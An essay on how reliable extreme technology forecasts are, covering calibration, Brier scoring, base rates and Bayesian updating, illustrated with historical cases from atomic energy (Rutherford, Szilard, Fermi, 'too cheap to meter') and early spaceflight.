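# How reliable extreme predictions about transformative technology are, especially early in a field

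## What an extreme prediction is and how it can be wrong

Technology forecasting means predicting what people will be able to build, when they will build it and what will follow. People who work on a new technology often predict that it will transform society on an unprecedented scale, while other experts, often just as well qualified, predict that it will never work. Governments, companies and researchers act on such predictions years before anyone can check them. Their reliability is hardest to judge early in a field, when there is little evidence.

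An engineer can predict how a new bridge will behave by studying thousands of old ones, but someone forecasting a machine that nobody has built must rely on a theory of what physical law allows, an analogy with an earlier invention, or a trend with only a few years of data. Any of these can be impressive without being reliable. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, distinguishes the strength of evidence (such as how warm a letter of recommendation is) from its weight (how credible the writer is). In experiments he ran with Dale Griffin, people paid too much attention to strength and too little to weight. They were overconfident when the evidence was striking but scant, and underconfident when it was plentiful but moderate. Evidence about a young technology tends to be striking but scant, such as one dramatic demonstration or one elegant calculation.

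Doubters work from the same thin evidence. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that nobody would fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. *Overconfident Pessimism* suggests that Wright could not see a solution and mistook this ignorance for knowledge that the solution was far away. It also describes scientists who agree that the future is very hard to predict and then say that a particular technology is more than fifty years off. These claims conflict, because someone who knows little about when a technology will arrive should allow for a wider range of dates, both earlier and later.

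### Content, confidence and the four parts of a forecast

A prediction can be extreme in content, meaning it describes change outside recorded experience, such as an economy that doubles every month or the end of disease. It can also be extreme in confidence, meaning the forecaster gives it a probability near 0 or 1. "There is a 5% chance that this machine will end disease" is extreme only in content. "This machine will never work" describes a world much like the present one, but it is extreme in confidence. It therefore needs as much support as any other claim to near-certainty, which is easy to miss because a flat dismissal sounds cautious.

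Most predictions follow from a world model, the forecaster's picture of the causes at work. A good world model does not guarantee a good forecast, partly because a prediction about technology usually combines claims about feasibility (whether anyone can build the technology), the date, adoption (whether it spreads at a cost people will accept), and the consequences for society.

Suppose that in 1960 an engineer predicts a machine that will scan a person's body and knit a complete suit to measure. She says it will exist by 1970, every home will have one, and clothing factories will close. A working machine arrives in 1995, but it costs as much as a car. The only buyers are a few hundred hospitals, which use it to make dressings for burns, and the clothing factories keep growing. The engineer was right that the machine could be built, but wrong about when it would arrive, who would buy it and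 what would happen to the factories. She understood yarn, needles and optics very well, but the rest of her forecast depended on wages, prices and taste, which were outside her expertise.

Bundling claims also makes it easy to overestimate the chance that all of them are true. If she was 80% sure of each of the four parts, given the parts before it, she should have been only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, sure of the whole story. People rarely do this multiplication, and a vivid story about the future tends to feel more likely than the probabilities of its parts allow.

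The engineer's pattern of error may be common. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post by a reader of many old technology predictions, suggests that futurists judged feasibility well as long as they respected known physics, but set their dates too early and showed little ability to foresee which products would sell or what the long-term social effects would be. Educated opinion in general badly underestimated what would become feasible. These are impressions rather than survey results, and one commenter warns that anyone who picks old predictions unsystematically will end up with the spectacular hits and misses. Another commenter notes that many writers foresaw airships long before one flew, but also predicted that airships would capture cities and sink navies, which depended on details such as the strength of the frame and wind drag.

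### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their record supports. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes an early example, 85 US Weather Bureau rain forecasts grouped by the stated chance of rain. It rained about half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when it was under 20%. The forecasts did help distinguish likely rain from unlikely rain, but the highest probabilities were far too high.

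The paper also introduced the score that now carries Brier's name. In its simplest form, the cost of a forecast is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the figures.) Low scores are good. A forecaster who gives 90% to something that fails pays 0.9², or 0.81. One who gave it 60% pays 0.36. Had the thing succeeded, they would have paid 0.01 and 0.16. Going from 60% to 90% therefore saves 0.15 when the forecaster is right and costs an extra 0.45 when the forecaster is wrong, a gamble that pays only for someone who is right more than three times in four.

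If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p has an average squared error of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so no forecaster can avoid it. The first comes from stating the wrong probability and is zero when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Someone whose predictions come true 60% of the time has an average error of 0.24 if they say 60% and 0.33 if they say 90%. Answering 50% to everything, which requires no knowledge, gives 0.25. An overconfident forecaster can therefore know something about the events and still score worse than someone who always says 50%. Brier warned that a forecaster who writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

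Extreme confidence is not a fault in itself. Brier thought forecasts near 0 and 1 were the most useful, provided they proved reliable. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. One bad miss doesn't prove overconfidence either, since events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. *Overconfident Pessimism* at first accused the scientists it discusses of overconfidence, then withdrew the charge because nobody had checked how their other predictions turned out.

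Over many forecasts, though, researchers usually find overconfidence. Kahneman and Tversky report in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) that when people give a range they are 98% sure of, the truth typically falls outside it more than 25% of the time, instead of 2%. People do give wider ranges when they know less, but not wide enough. The distance from London to Tel Aviv fell outside 15% of people's ranges, while the distance from New Delhi to Peking, which is about as far, fell outside 28%. Moore and Healy likewise report in *Trouble With Overconfidence* that 90% ranges contain the truth less than half the time.

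Professional forecasters can be overconfident too. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts in which the experts were 53% confident but right 23% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were right about two times in three. Overconfidence also seems to depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared economic forecasters' squared errors with their stated uncertainty. At one to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times as large as the stated uncertainty implied, while at less than a year the forecasters were, if anything, too cautious. The margins of error are wide, and for inflation the overconfidence could be due to chance.

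Weather forecasters are the well-known exception to overconfidence. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the forecasters' good calibration on next-day temperatures to repetition, since similar conditions recur and the answer arrives the next day. A person predicting the first working example of something has neither advantage. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% ranges on questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Readers could have answered "between 0 and 100", but their ranges for a question about programming contests were so narrow and scattered that at most half could turn out to contain the right answer. Carlini saw the same overconfidence on the other questions, both among people who dismiss AI and among people who expect it to take everyone's job.

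### The inside view and the outside view

One remedy is to find a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, and forecast from the base rate, which is the share of those cases in which the event happened. This is called taking the outside view. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* attributes much excessive optimism to the inside view, because it bases the forecast on a plan, and plans seldom include the things that go wrong.

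In *The outside view*, Collins retells how Kahneman and a team writing a textbook estimated how long it would take to finish. An expert on the team gave an estimate much like everyone else's. Kahneman then asked how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and added that this team was slightly below average. The expert had known all this when making the estimate a few minutes earlier but had not used it. The team took eight years to finish the book, and nobody ever used it.

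The details of a case should still affect the forecast, and Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to decide how much. Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, and novels of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The editor can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so their method rescales the 80% to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, then moves the forecast 0.6 of the way from the average to the editor's estimate. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. An editor with no skill should predict 4,000 for every such book.

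Enthusiasts can fairly object that this method will almost never predict anything exceptional, even though exceptional things do happen. Kahneman and Tversky accept this but answer that a fallible forecaster can predict a few exceptional cases correctly only by wrongly calling many ordinary ones exceptional. That seems right for a single best guess, but the editor can forecast 8,800 copies and also give the book a 3% chance of becoming a runaway best-seller. When the stakes are large, that 3% chance may matter more than the best guess.

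The more serious problem with the outside view is finding the right class of past cases to compare with. A proposed new kind of reactor could be classed with power stations, large construction projects, or technologies that physicists have promised, and these classes have different base rates. Kahneman and Tversky concede that some questions, such as when a cure for leukaemia will arrive, have hardly any comparable cases. It sometimes helps to compare a different quantity. For example, the percentages by which two unlike inventions overran their budgets can be compared even though their costs may not be comparable.

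### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way of combining a starting probability with new evidence. The prior is the probability held before the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With the prior written as odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

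Suppose a claim starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and evidence arrives that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 20 to 99, and the probability is 20/119, about 17%. Strong evidence can therefore leave an improbable claim probably false, though a critic who still puts it at 1% is also mistaken. Someone who started at even odds would reach 95% on the same evidence. Because two people can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree widely about the claim, a large part of any dispute over extreme claims is the choice of a prior, the probability held before seeing the evidence. A base rate, which is a fact about past cases, often supplies the prior.

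A second, equally strong piece of evidence would raise the 17% to about 80%, but only if it is independent of the first, and early in a field it often isn't. Three arguments for a technology may all rest on one theory, in which case a forecaster who multiplies the odds by 20 for each argument counts the theory three times. Other evidence is weaker than it looks because it would appear even if the prediction were false. Inventions that fail also attract confident founders and excited investors, so this enthusiasm has a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

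Justifying near-certainty takes a lot of evidence. A commenter in the forum discussion *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities* notes that moving from 0.01% to 1% takes more evidence than moving from 10% to 90% (the likelihood ratios are 101 and 81). The discussion was about human extinction from AI, and it began by asking how anyone can be nearly sure of anything without settled theory or data, a question that applies to any young field. One commenter compared the situation to an airliner whose pilot has lost every control but the throttle. Nobody can predict where the plane will come down, but it certainly will, and few of the possible places are good ones. Another commenter replied that a ship nobody can steer just floats harmlessly.

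Both comparisons are sound within limits, and ignorance alone can't settle which one fits. Settling that takes a model of the world and some reason to trust it. The most useful reason is a record of predictions made before the outcomes were known, because these can test the model. If an event had a 90% probability beforehand under one model and 10% under its rivals, its occurrence multiplies the odds on that model by nine. An explanation fitted to the event afterwards is much weaker evidence, because proponents of the rival models can usually produce one too.

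### Why famous wrong quotations mislead

Popular writers on this subject often argue from quotations. The best-known, that everything that can be invented has been invented, is attributed to Charles Duell, head of the US Patent Office, in 1899. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, found no significant evidence that he said it. Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, traced the line from a series of corporate advertisements in 1985 to a 1984 collection of experts' mistakes, which had copied it from a 1981 collection that gave no source. In his report for 1899, Duell recorded about 3,000 more patents than the year before and asked Congress to improve the patent system.

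The same 1981 book contains the earliest known record of IBM's Thomas Watson saying in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. According to Shapiro, in *Our Daily Bleg*, the quote is a garbled version of a 1953 remark to stockholders about one particular machine, for which IBM had expected five orders on a sales trip and got 18. Ken Olsen, founder of the computer maker DEC, supposedly said in 1977 that there was no reason for anyone to have a computer at home. Snopes explains that Olsen was rejecting a central computer that would run the household, including its lights and meals, and that he had ordinary computers at home at the time. Shapiro (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, found no record of the sentence from anywhere near 1977.

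Genuine quotations are not much better as evidence. Compilers choose them because they were wrong and leave out the dismissals that were correct. A perfectly calibrated expert who dismisses 100 inventions with 95% confidence each will be wrong about five of them on average, and a compiler could quote only those five. The quotations also rarely include a probability, so we can't score their calibration. Some may not even be predictions. As a commenter on *Overconfident Pessimism* observes, a remark that there is little demand for computers may have accurately described demand for the computers then on sale.

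Famous successes mislead in much the same way. Denrell and Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the available information seldom predict them. Those who do are more often people who overreact to what they have just seen, and occasionally one of them is right.

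The seven cases that follow, from atomic energy to current AI, are well documented, and in them the stakes were high and the experts often disagreed. They are not a random sample, so the share of predictions that came true among them is almost no evidence of how often extreme predictions come true in general. Estimating that rate requires forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out, and a few researchers have scored such collections. Studying a single case closely can show which part of a forecast failed and what the forecaster could have known at the time.

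## Atomic energy: dismissed in 1933, oversold after 1954

Physicists knew that atoms held enormous energy nearly forty years before anyone could use it. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings without burning. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) trace the long argument that followed over whether people would ever control this energy.

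Ernest Rutherford, who became the leading nuclear physicist of his time, explained in a 1904 textbook why all atoms might hold a great deal of energy. Radium gives off measurable heat as it decays. Uranium and thorium decay the same way but much more slowly, so they should release about as much heat in total. Since radioactive elements have no special chemical properties apart from being heavy, Rutherford saw no reason to think that ordinary elements held less energy. If anyone learned to control the rate of decay, he wrote, a small quantity of matter would yield an enormous amount of energy. Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked with him in Montreal, later put the energy at nearly a million times what anyone had obtained from the same weight of matter before, but added that nobody yet knew how to release it.

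Rutherford was right about uranium and thorium but only partly right about the other elements. By the 1920s physicists knew from precise atomic weights that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking up, while hydrogen would release it by fusing into helium. The larger gap in the argument was that Rutherford and Soddy had a good estimate of how much energy there was but no method for getting it out.

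In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956, after which the survivors set up a world government. In reality, Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie discovered artificial radioactivity in 1934, the United States used atomic bombs in 1945, and no world government followed. Wells's dates are impressively close, but he was writing fiction and attached no probabilities to any of these events. His bombs also worked by speeding up radioactive decay, which is not how real ones work. Rutherford was right when he told an American audience in 1914 that every attempt to change the rate of decay had failed and that Wells's idea did not look promising.

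Several scientists in the 1920s were sure that someone would eventually release atomic energy. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that it was inevitable, though it might happen soon or take a century. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane also expected success, but only after people had travelled to the Moon. In fact, it came more than twenty years before the Moon landing. Vernadsky's forecast held up better, largely because he admitted how uncertain he was about the date.

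### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Newspapers promised boundless energy and the end of manual labour. Rutherford attacked these predictions in September 1933 at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science.

Rutherford's exact words matter, but sources report them differently. In the version Badash and colleagues quote, anyone who says we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" is talking moonshine. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the journal Nature's account of the meeting, left out the qualifier and called such hopes "the merest moonshine". A footnote in Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) gives a third version, from a biography of Rutherford, in which he says that we cannot control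 atomic energy to any commercial extent and are "not likely ever to be able to do so".

Whether Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic energy counts as a failed prediction depends on which wording is used. The version with the qualifier correctly described the state of physics at the time, while the version with "not likely ever" is a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

Rutherford had good grounds for dismissing the machine. An atom's nucleus is tiny and has a positive charge, which repels protons, so almost all of them miss. In a 1936 lecture he said that only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. Each hit released about 17 million electron volts (MeV), far more than the few electron volts of a chemical reaction. But if each proton takes 1 MeV to accelerate, the machine uses 100 million MeV to release 17, or about six million times as much energy as it produces. Ernest Lawrence,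 who was building accelerators at Berkeley, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". Yet even with a thousandfold improvement in aim, the machine would have used thousands of times more energy than it released.

The calculation assumes that energy must be supplied for every particle fired. It would not apply to a reaction that produced its own particles. James Chadwick had already discovered the most suitable particle, the neutron, in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932. Because a neutron has no charge, a nucleus doesn't repel it, and even a slow one can enter. When someone asked the Soviet physicist Lev Landau in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he replied that it seemed so with charged particles, but that a reaction started by neutrons and releasing more neutrons would solve the problem.

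Rutherford partly revised his view in the 1936 lecture, saying that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy. The same month Niels Bohr, who knew the neutron experiments well, told the Royal Danish Academy that practical nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned. Bohr's remark is harder to excuse than Rutherford's, because he treated a few years of disappointing results as a trend that would continue.

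### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. He had read Wells's novel the year before and regarded it only as fiction. The speech annoyed him, and he later recalled that he thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards, while crossing a street, though historians dispute the exact date.

Suppose that a neutron enters a nucleus and makes it release more neutrons, and that on average *k* of these go on to do the same to other nuclei. After *n* rounds, one neutron has led to

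*k*ⁿ

neutrons. If *k* is 2, there are about a thousand after ten rounds and a million after twenty. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If it is exactly 1, the reaction continues at a steady rate, as in a power station. Size matters because neutrons escape through the surface. Doubling the width of a lump of material multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four, so a larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons. Above some critical size, *k* passes 1.

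Szilard saw most of this before anyone had found a material in which it would work. He first tried to interest Rutherford in a chain reaction that used charged particles, which would have had the same problem with misses as the proton machine. Szilard later told a friend that he was thrown out of Rutherford's office. In March 1934 he began applying for a British patent on a chain reaction with neutrons, and later assigned it to the Admiralty to keep it secret.

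The patent is a strange mixture of right and wrong. Its main example is a chain with two alternating steps:

carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron

Szilard's chain depended on the double neutron, a hypothetical particle made of two neutrons, and he had no good evidence that it existed. In the final version of 1935, he added another hypothetical particle, made of four neutrons. Even if double neutrons existed, each pair of steps would release only about 3.3 MeV, a sixtieth of what splitting a uranium nucleus releases. The steps would also use up one particle for each one they produced, so *k* could never exceed 1, and any loss of particles would end the reaction.

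Szilard also proposed a version that would multiply:

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + neutron + neutron

This reaction has the right form for a growing chain reaction, but it consumes about 1.7 MeV of energy each time, so it cannot keep itself going. Szilard's mistake was understandable because the published mass of helium was wrong, which made beryllium look heavy enough to fall apart on its own. The physicist Hans Bethe later found the error.

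Szilard's application of March 1934 contained a passage much closer to the truth, which is missing from the granted patent. It described chains carried by ordinary neutrons alone, in elements heavy enough to release energy by breaking into parts, and named uranium and thorium as examples. Uranium was the right answer, but his reason for naming it was poor. He pointed out that both elements emit alpha particles, which does not show that they will release neutrons when struck. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, even though it emits alpha particles.

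A physicist reading Szilard's patent in 1934 could reasonably have put it aside, because it described a device that could not work and relied on particles nobody had seen. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reports that leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable, and that they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. Readers today can easily call Szilard a prophet because they know which parts of the patent were correct.

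Szilard's defenders reply that this gives him too little credit. His colleagues had not read the patent, so they can't have rejected it for its details. They did not believe the idea was physically possible. Rutherford had speculated about double neutrons in 1920, the error about beryllium came from other people's measurements, and inventors normally draft patents broadly to cover every variant they can think of. Szilard also understood that a mass above the critical size could explode.

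Both sides seem to have been right about different things. Szilard's general claim, that an element which releases two neutrons for each one it absorbs would sustain a chain reaction, was correct and far ahead of its time. His specific claims about which elements would do this were mostly wrong. He wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements and estimated the cost at £2,000. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money for him and couldn't. The failure to run the survey is hard to defend, because even someone who gave the idea only a 2% chance might have thought it well worth £2,000 to check.

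### Fission and Fermi's 10%

By the end of 1938 Szilard had given up. His latest candidate, indium, had failed, and on 21 December he wrote to ask the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.

That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann fired neutrons at uranium and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the neutron makes the uranium nucleus stretch like a drop of liquid until it breaks in two, releasing about 200 MeV. Frisch called this fission. Physicists predicted the neutrino and the Higgs boson long before anyone found them, but *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) calls fission "totally unexpected". Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been bombarding uranium since 1934 and believed it was making new, heavier elements. When Frisch explained fission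 to Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and said they had all been fools. In late January Szilard cabled the Admiralty to keep the patent after all.

Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended on how many neutrons fission released, if any. Frisch at first thought there must be too few, since uranium deposits still existed. Rutherford had once reassured a friend with a similar argument, that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago on such an ancient planet. In 1972 French scientists discovered that it had happened about two billion years ago, when a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon ran as a natural reactor without causing a catastrophe.

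Fermi was by then at Columbia University in New York. Szilard wanted physicists to keep any results on neutrons secret from Germany and asked their colleague Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

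On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons, using radium that Szilard had rented with borrowed money. Teams in New York and Paris estimated that each fission released 2 to 3.5 neutrons (the correct figure is about 2.5). Fermi built dozens of experimental piles of uranium and graphite, and one of them sustained a chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, less than four years after he had dismissed the idea with "Nuts!"

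In 1939 many physicists still doubted that anyone could make an atomic bomb. Weart reports that Bohr, Fermi and the French team thought it would take many years, if it ever happened. They were right about the bomb they had in mind, which needed tons of natural uranium. But they had not seriously considered separating uranium-235, uranium's rare fissionable isotope, or making plutonium, which had not yet been discovered. Like Rutherford, they had analysed one device correctly but had not foreseen the different device that worked.

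### What such cases prove about experts

The philosopher Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the risks of AI, have used Rutherford and Fermi to argue that a leading authority's confident dismissal is poor evidence that a technology is impossible or far off. Both also cite Wilbur Wright's remark that flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky adds that the atomic bomb surprised almost everyone outside the secret projects that built it. The Fermi story also appears in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI.

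The cases look less clear-cut up close, as Ord's footnotes partly acknowledge. Rutherford's speech calling atomic energy moonshine prompted Szilard to conceive the chain reaction, so it is less surprising that, in the popular telling, the idea came the next morning. This hardly excuses Rutherford's dismissal, since he could not have foreseen that it would provoke someone to refute it.

Rutherford may also have played down atomic energy on purpose, to keep attention away from its military uses. In 1916 he said he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people had learned to live in peace, and around 1930 he quietly told a British defence official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country. But he was scornful in private too. After Szilard's visit he complained to the first person he met in the corridor that the proposal was impractical. His doubts were probably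 sincere, at least about charged particles.

The evidence for Wright's remark is his own recollection from 1908. He made it once, in private, during years of work on the problem, and he kept working. This tells us little about how far to trust forecasts that experts make in public after careful thought.

Fermi's 10% may not have been a mistake, since a single miss can't show that he was overconfident. The number also comes from Szilard's memory, about twenty years later. A better criticism is that Fermi's wording was misleading. He gave the figure only because Rabi asked, and most people who heard just "remote possibility", let alone "Nuts!", would have guessed a probability far below 10% and prepared for the wrong outcome.

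The choice of cases is a more serious problem than these details. Ord and Yudkowsky were looking for dismissals that failed, and they would have found some whether experts are usually right or usually wrong, as with the famous wrong quotations. A handful of striking examples therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's estimate of how reliable experts are.

If the hundred most important inventions include both the aeroplane and the atomic bomb, then at least 2% of them badly surprised leading experts. That is enough reason not to treat an expert's "never" as nearly certain, though it doesn't tell us what probability to use instead. It seems more useful to ask what a particular dismissal is based on. Rutherford based his case against proton machines on a measured loss of millions to one, and that case still holds. If he did say "not likely ever", that was because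 he hadn't thought of another way to release atomic energy.

### "Too cheap to meter"

On 25 January 1939, as American physicists were rushing to confirm fission, Szilard described the discovery to Lewis Strauss, a New York banker. Szilard feared that it would lead to atomic bombs but doubted that it would produce electricity at a competitive price. Fifteen years later Strauss, by then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted the end of great famines, effortless travel under the sea and a much longer human lifespan.

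Some defenders of nuclear power say Strauss was talking about fusion, on which the AEC had a secret programme. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, rejects this in *Too Cheap to Meter*. He found nothing in Strauss's papers to support it, and the speech was about fission. A few days later, a reporter asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), and he repeated the prediction, saying the day might be close at hand and that he hoped to live to see it. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

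Strauss told his audience that a serious government body should not make predictions and that he was offering his own, so he was not speaking for the AEC or the industry. William Laurence, the New York Times science reporter, took up the prediction enthusiastically, but it annoyed the electricity companies. The trade magazine Electrical World called it a delusion. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. A former AEC commissioner later said that nobody had taken it very seriously.

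The Cleveland objection is the central one, because customers pay for the power station, the wires, the staff and the interest on the loans as well as the fuel. If fuel is a fifth of the bill, free fuel makes electricity only 20% cheaper, and even that saving can disappear if the power station costs more to build than a coal plant. Strauss, like Soddy, was impressed by how much energy a kilogram of nuclear fuel contains, but he could not have worked out the cost of a reactor from nuclear physics.

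Few people believed Strauss, so his phrase is weak evidence that experts in general were overconfident about nuclear power. Official forecasts are better evidence. Marvel and May's *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* reports that the US Energy Information Administration expected the country to have 1,200 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2000, the output of roughly 1,200 large reactors. The actual figure was 98 GW. The forecast included almost 700 GW of growth in the 1990s alone, but capacity fell slightly during that decade.

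Part of the error came from overestimating demand. 1,200 GW of reactors running 70% of the time would have generated about 7,400 terawatt-hours a year, nearly twice the electricity the United States produced in 2000. The forecast would have failed even if nuclear power had replaced every other source. Marvel and May show that models from the early 1970s greatly overestimated the country's total energy use in 2000 because they extended the trend of a period when oil was cheap and few people tried to save energy. Then oil prices jumped, and people and companies used energy more efficiently. Only one forecast in their comparison came close, and its author was trying to show that a future powered by renewable energy was possible, not to predict what would happen.

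Nuclear power also supplied a much smaller share of electricity than its planners expected, about a fifth of the US total in 2000. Reactors cost far more to build than early estimates suggested. Regulators tightened safety rules while plants were under construction, delays added years of interest, and utilities that no longer needed the extra power cancelled their orders. Economists still disagree about how much of the cost increase was due to regulation. Nuclear power has since had to compete with cheap gas and increasingly cheap wind and solar power, and US capacity is still roughly 100 GW.

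## Spaceflight: correct physics and a wrong timetable

The pioneers of spaceflight had a stronger basis for prediction than Rutherford and Soddy because they could calculate what a rocket would need. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an equation for how much fuel a rocket needs to reach a given speed, and it still holds. Forecasts of when people would live on the Moon or land on Mars have been much less reliable, even when they came from engineers who understood the equation.

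### The rocket equation

A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backward. Momentum is conserved, so the rocket gains as much forward momentum as the gas gains backward. Suppose the gas leaves at 3 km/s and the rocket throws off 1% of its mass. Its speed then rises by about 1% of 3 km/s, or 30 metres per second. Throwing off 1% of what remains adds another 30 metres per second, and so on. Each equal gain in speed uses up the same fraction of the remaining mass, and most of that mass is fuel the rocket has not yet burned. Adding up all the small steps gives

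Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv is the total gain in speed, vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass at the start, m₁ is its mass when the fuel is gone, and ln is the natural logarithm.

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 km/s. Gravity and air resistance slow the rocket on the way up, so engineers plan for about 9.4 km/s in total. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, the logarithm must equal 9.4/3, or 3.13, which makes the mass ratio m₀/m₁ about 23. A rocket that weighs 100 tonnes on the ground can therefore weigh only 4.4 tonnes when it reaches orbit. If its tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as the fuel, they come to 9.6 tonnes, so the rocket can't reach orbit even with no payload.

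The solution is to drop the empty tanks during the flight. If a first stage provides half the speed, 4.7 km/s, it needs a mass ratio of only 4.8. It burns 79 tonnes of fuel, then drops away with its 8 tonnes of tanks and engines, leaving 13 tonnes. A second stage provides the other half of the speed. It burns about 10 tonnes of fuel and has 1 tonne of tanks and engines, which leaves 1.7 tonnes for the payload. The rocket now works with the same fuel and materials as before. Harper (1946) explained the idea to the public in *Dawn of the Space Age*, eleven years before the first satellite. He described a large rocket that would carry a small one above the air and release it at top speed, fast enough to hit the Moon.

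### Two dismissals and their errors

On 13 January 1920 the New York Times published an editorial, *A Severe Strain on the Credulity*, about the American physicist Robert Goddard, who had suggested that a rocket could reach the Moon. The writer thought Goddard's rocket was a promising way to explore the upper atmosphere, but argued that beyond the air it would need "something better than a vacuum against which to react". The writer also accused Goddard of not understanding action and reaction.

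A rocket pushes against its own exhaust, and the equation contains no term for the surroundings. The mistake was to suppose that a rocket pushes against the air. Air reduces thrust, because its pressure resists the escaping gas. Scientific American described experiments in which a rocket produced more thrust at one fifteen-hundredth of normal air pressure than at normal pressure. The Times printed a correction in July 1969, when Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

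Alexander Bickerton, a chemist who had once taught Rutherford, made a subtler mistake in 1926. He calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, while nitroglycerine, which he took to be the most violent explosive, releases less than 1,500 calories per gram. He concluded that spaceflight was impossible because the explosive had only a tenth of the energy it needed to escape, even with nothing to carry.

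Both of Bickerton's figures are about right, but the fuel doesn't have to escape. A rocket burns most of it early and leaves it behind, so one gram of payload can draw on the energy of many grams of fuel. Gas leaving at 3 km/s carries about 1,100 calories per gram, which is less than nitroglycerine releases. Ignoring losses to gravity and air, the rocket equation gives a mass ratio of about 42 for escape, or 41 grams of fuel for each gram that escapes. Those 41 grams supply about 44,000 calories, nearly three times what Bickerton said was needed.

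Clarke (1962), in *Hazards of Prophecy*, sorted mistaken dismissals into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the critic has all the facts but will not accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the critic reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke's example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of. Within decades, astronomers were finding out by splitting starlight into its colours.

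Clarke put the scientists who mocked space travel in the first group, people who follow the physics to its conclusion and then lose their nerve, since the equations were already in print. The Times writer and Bickerton don't fit that group well, because they got the physics wrong. Such errors seem to deserve their own category, as the only kind of failure that other people can readily catch. A competent physics student could have found either mistake in an afternoon, but nobody in 1835 could have shown Comte the instrument that would prove him wrong.

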